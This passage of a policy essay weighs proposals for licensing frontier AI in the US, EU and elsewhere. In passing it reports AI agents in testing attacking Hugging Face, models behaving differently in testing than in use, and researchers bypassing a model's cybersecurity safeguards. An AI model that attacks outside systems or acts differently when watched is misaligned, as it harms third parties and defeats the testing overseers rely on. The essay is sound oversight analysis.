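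But a developer would only have to take part to comply. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company whose model did badly on every test could still release it. The department would not approve models, so it would have no approval to revoke. A company that refused to take part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. At its August rate, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue every eight minutes, so the minimum fine would not deter it.

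The programme would mainly gather evidence for a permanent system. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend one to Congress, including standards and licensing requirements, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This fits the 2023 paper's advice to develop tests before imposing strict rules. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" certain to grow into active regulation. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

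Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan in July 2026. The bill would license independent organisations to assess AI developers, rather than license the models themselves. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would issue the licences, and audit requirements would depend on a developer's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and seek civil or criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

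This power would cover work inside the laboratory, which the Energy Department bill's release ban would not. But the company could proceed until the secretary acted, and "imminent" is a hard standard to meet, as people who sue over future harms in federal court have found. An official who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe over five years might have no power to act.

An earlier draft by the same sponsors would also have stopped states from strengthening their frontier safety laws. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports Anton Leicht's argument that this would be a worthwhile trade, because the bill would start building the federal capacity to govern AI and waiting for a better one would lose time.

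In September, Senate negotiators considered a proposal closer to a veto. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, reprinted by Ya Libnan, 2026) describes a draft under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. A judge would be a useful check on a political appointee, but if the government had to win in court first, it would again carry the burden of proof, which licensing places on the company.

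Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a licensing system in a bill of 23 September. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. After that, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, a company would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and separate approval to release a model, and would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities. A company that broke the law could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department could also order a company to take a dangerous system offline or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could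 ban powerful AI in the US*.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Models already on sale arguably do that. Casar has promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but a court would apply the words of the statute. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition is narrower, because the system must also be able to work by itself for long periods and be potentially capable of changing itself in ways that could escape human control.

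Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposed ban, and one of them, Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill was still in committee in early November and, like the other bills, will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

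### An unwritten licence

The federal government has already restricted frontier models without any of these bills. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around some of the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's new Fable model, and the government imposed export controls on Fable and the related Mythos. Export rules treat giving a foreign national access as an export, even inside the United States, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). The restriction was temporary.

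This case complicates both sides' arguments about whether existing law is enough. Export controls took a model off the market far faster than any lawsuit could have, but they did so indirectly, because the legal objection was to foreign access. A company able to check every user's nationality might have kept selling the same model to Americans.

Kahn concludes that the United States now has a mandatory licensing regime that is "ad hoc and opaque". Many security experts told the government that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not act against. Dean Ball, who briefly helped shape the administration's AI policy, said the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret", and that officials enforce them more harshly against organisations they dislike. Officially, the system is voluntary. According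 to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed an order the same month creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

Anthropic asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could require published criteria and written reasons and allow appeals, but it could not guarantee that officials would use them honestly, especially now that the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies at will. Sachs himself warns that no administration should be able to use licences to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to models.

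### Europe's duties without a licence

The European Union regulates the largest models but does not require developers to get permission to release them. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice under which developers send the Commission a safety report by the time they release a model. European officials, like Californian ones, may therefore not learn of a danger until the day of release.

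These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A recall resembles the loss of a licence, except that the Commission has to justify it, and people may already be using the model by then.

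The maximum fine under the European rules is 3 per cent of worldwide sales, or about $390 million on the $13 billion that Kahn reports as OpenAI's 2025 revenue. In California the limit is $1 million per violation. No European fine is known so far, and the Commission has not announced formal proceedings over the 2026 break-ins.

### Capture, queues and too few officials

Sacks calls any regulatory agency for AI "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts long waits for approval and rules so burdensome that only companies like Anthropic could easily comply. There is some precedent for suspicion of companies that ask for regulation. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* treats Anthropic as sincere, but recalls that Facebook also asked for regulation, in what felt like a calculated effort to shift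 responsibility to legislators who could not handle it. Anderljung and colleagues concede that even competent regulation can strengthen established companies.

Amodei replies that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, but the comparison is weak because kitchen inspections are cheap. The economics of frontier AI do support Amodei, because a start-up that can afford 10^26 operations of training can also afford the paperwork, and the cost of computing already keeps most rivals out. But the exemptions, like SB 53's penalty clause, would spare the companies least able to pay damages.

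Officials can also come to share the views of the companies they regulate, particularly if they depend on those companies for expertise and future jobs. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating staff between roles and requiring a waiting period before regulators can work for companies they have supervised. But the government has to recruit the experts first, and AI companies pay far more.

The Food and Drug Administration had a similar shortage, so in 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire reviewers. Over the following decade, typical review times fell from about two years to about one. Frontier developers could easily afford such fees, but an agency funded by its licensees has a reason to please them. The Sanders-Casar pause would presumably give companies an unusual incentive to lobby for the department's budget, because they could not resume advanced development until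 it had its staff.

### What an examiner could test

Drug regulators know roughly what a trial has to show, but there is no agreed test that would show a frontier model to be safe. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a robust set of evaluations did not yet exist, and that models sometimes behave differently in testing and in use. A licensing authority that relied on existing tests might approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence in it. Requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban, because no developer could provide it.

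Part of the answer is to license how a company works as well as what it releases. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold. According to Kahn, its new controls include monitoring models' written reasoning during training and evaluation, and running tests in environments where the internet is harder to reach. An inspector could check such measures without deciding whether a model has good values.

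Licence conditions on development would also address harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face, so a rule covering only releases would not have applied. If a development licence had required isolated test machines, an inspector could have acted on the warning signs in May, and OpenAI could have lost permission to run such tests.

The authority would still eventually have to decide whether to allow the model's public release, and, much like the juries in Weil's proposal, it would have to estimate small probabilities it could not measure. But it would make those estimates before release, when a refusal could still prevent the harm.

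### Foreign and open models

Sacks also argues that licensing would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". An American agency has no authority over a training run in Shenzhen, and the danger might increase if American caution let a less careful developer take the lead. Kahn reported that the June export controls delighted China's open-source AI developers, a small early sign of this risk.

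Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public. Officials look mainly at political content, so the assessment does little to prevent loss of control of AI, but it shows that a country can require approval and still compete.

Sachs answers the China objection by proposing an international agreement. He argues that inspectors could verify compliance because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and frontier training needs huge data centres. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, Trump rejected cooperation on AI and agreed only to a channel for communicating about incidents. Without an agreement, an American licence would reduce only the risk from American developers, though they currently have the most capable models.

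Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make licensing harder. Sacks thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", and licensing would concentrate control of it in a few companies and one government. Anderljung and colleagues generally regard open release as a public good because it lets academics study models and hold their makers to account. They compare delaying the release of a dangerous model to keeping a security flaw secret until engineers have fixed it. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their specific risks.

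Revoking a licence has little effect once people have copied a model's weights, so an authority should demand stronger evidence before it approves their release. It should also consider which models are already available, because refusing to license an American model does little to protect people if a foreign one with the same dangerous abilities is free to download.

### Licensing the engineers

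In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes that individual engineers should need standardised training and a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to follow binding technical and ethical standards written by their own profession. An engineer who made basic errors in a medical system would be guilty of malpractice and could lose the right to work. Sharma thinks that the government lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone, and that plaintiffs have had little success suing technology companies.

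Licensing engineers would affect decisions inside the company long before release and would not depend on testing the finished model. It would also give employees a reason to refuse an order, and their employer could not easily get around the refusal because any other licensed engineer would be bound by the same rules. The OpenAI and DeepMind staff who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill might have more influence at work if their profession forbade certain experiments.

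American experience with licensing engineers is discouraging, though, because most states exempt those who work for manufacturers, so the people who design cars and appliances usually need no licence. Self-policing also raises an antitrust problem. In a 2015 case about dentists in North Carolina, the Supreme Court held that a state licensing board run by members of the profession is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. A board of AI engineers that forbade work on models above a certain ability would need that supervision to be immune, so it would still depend on the officials Sharma hopes to rely on less.

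Responsibility is also harder to assign than in medicine, where a surgeon performs the operation. Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, and each may do competent work on a part that looks harmless. AI systems increasingly do the engineering, so fewer important decisions would be made or reviewed by someone who could lose a licence.
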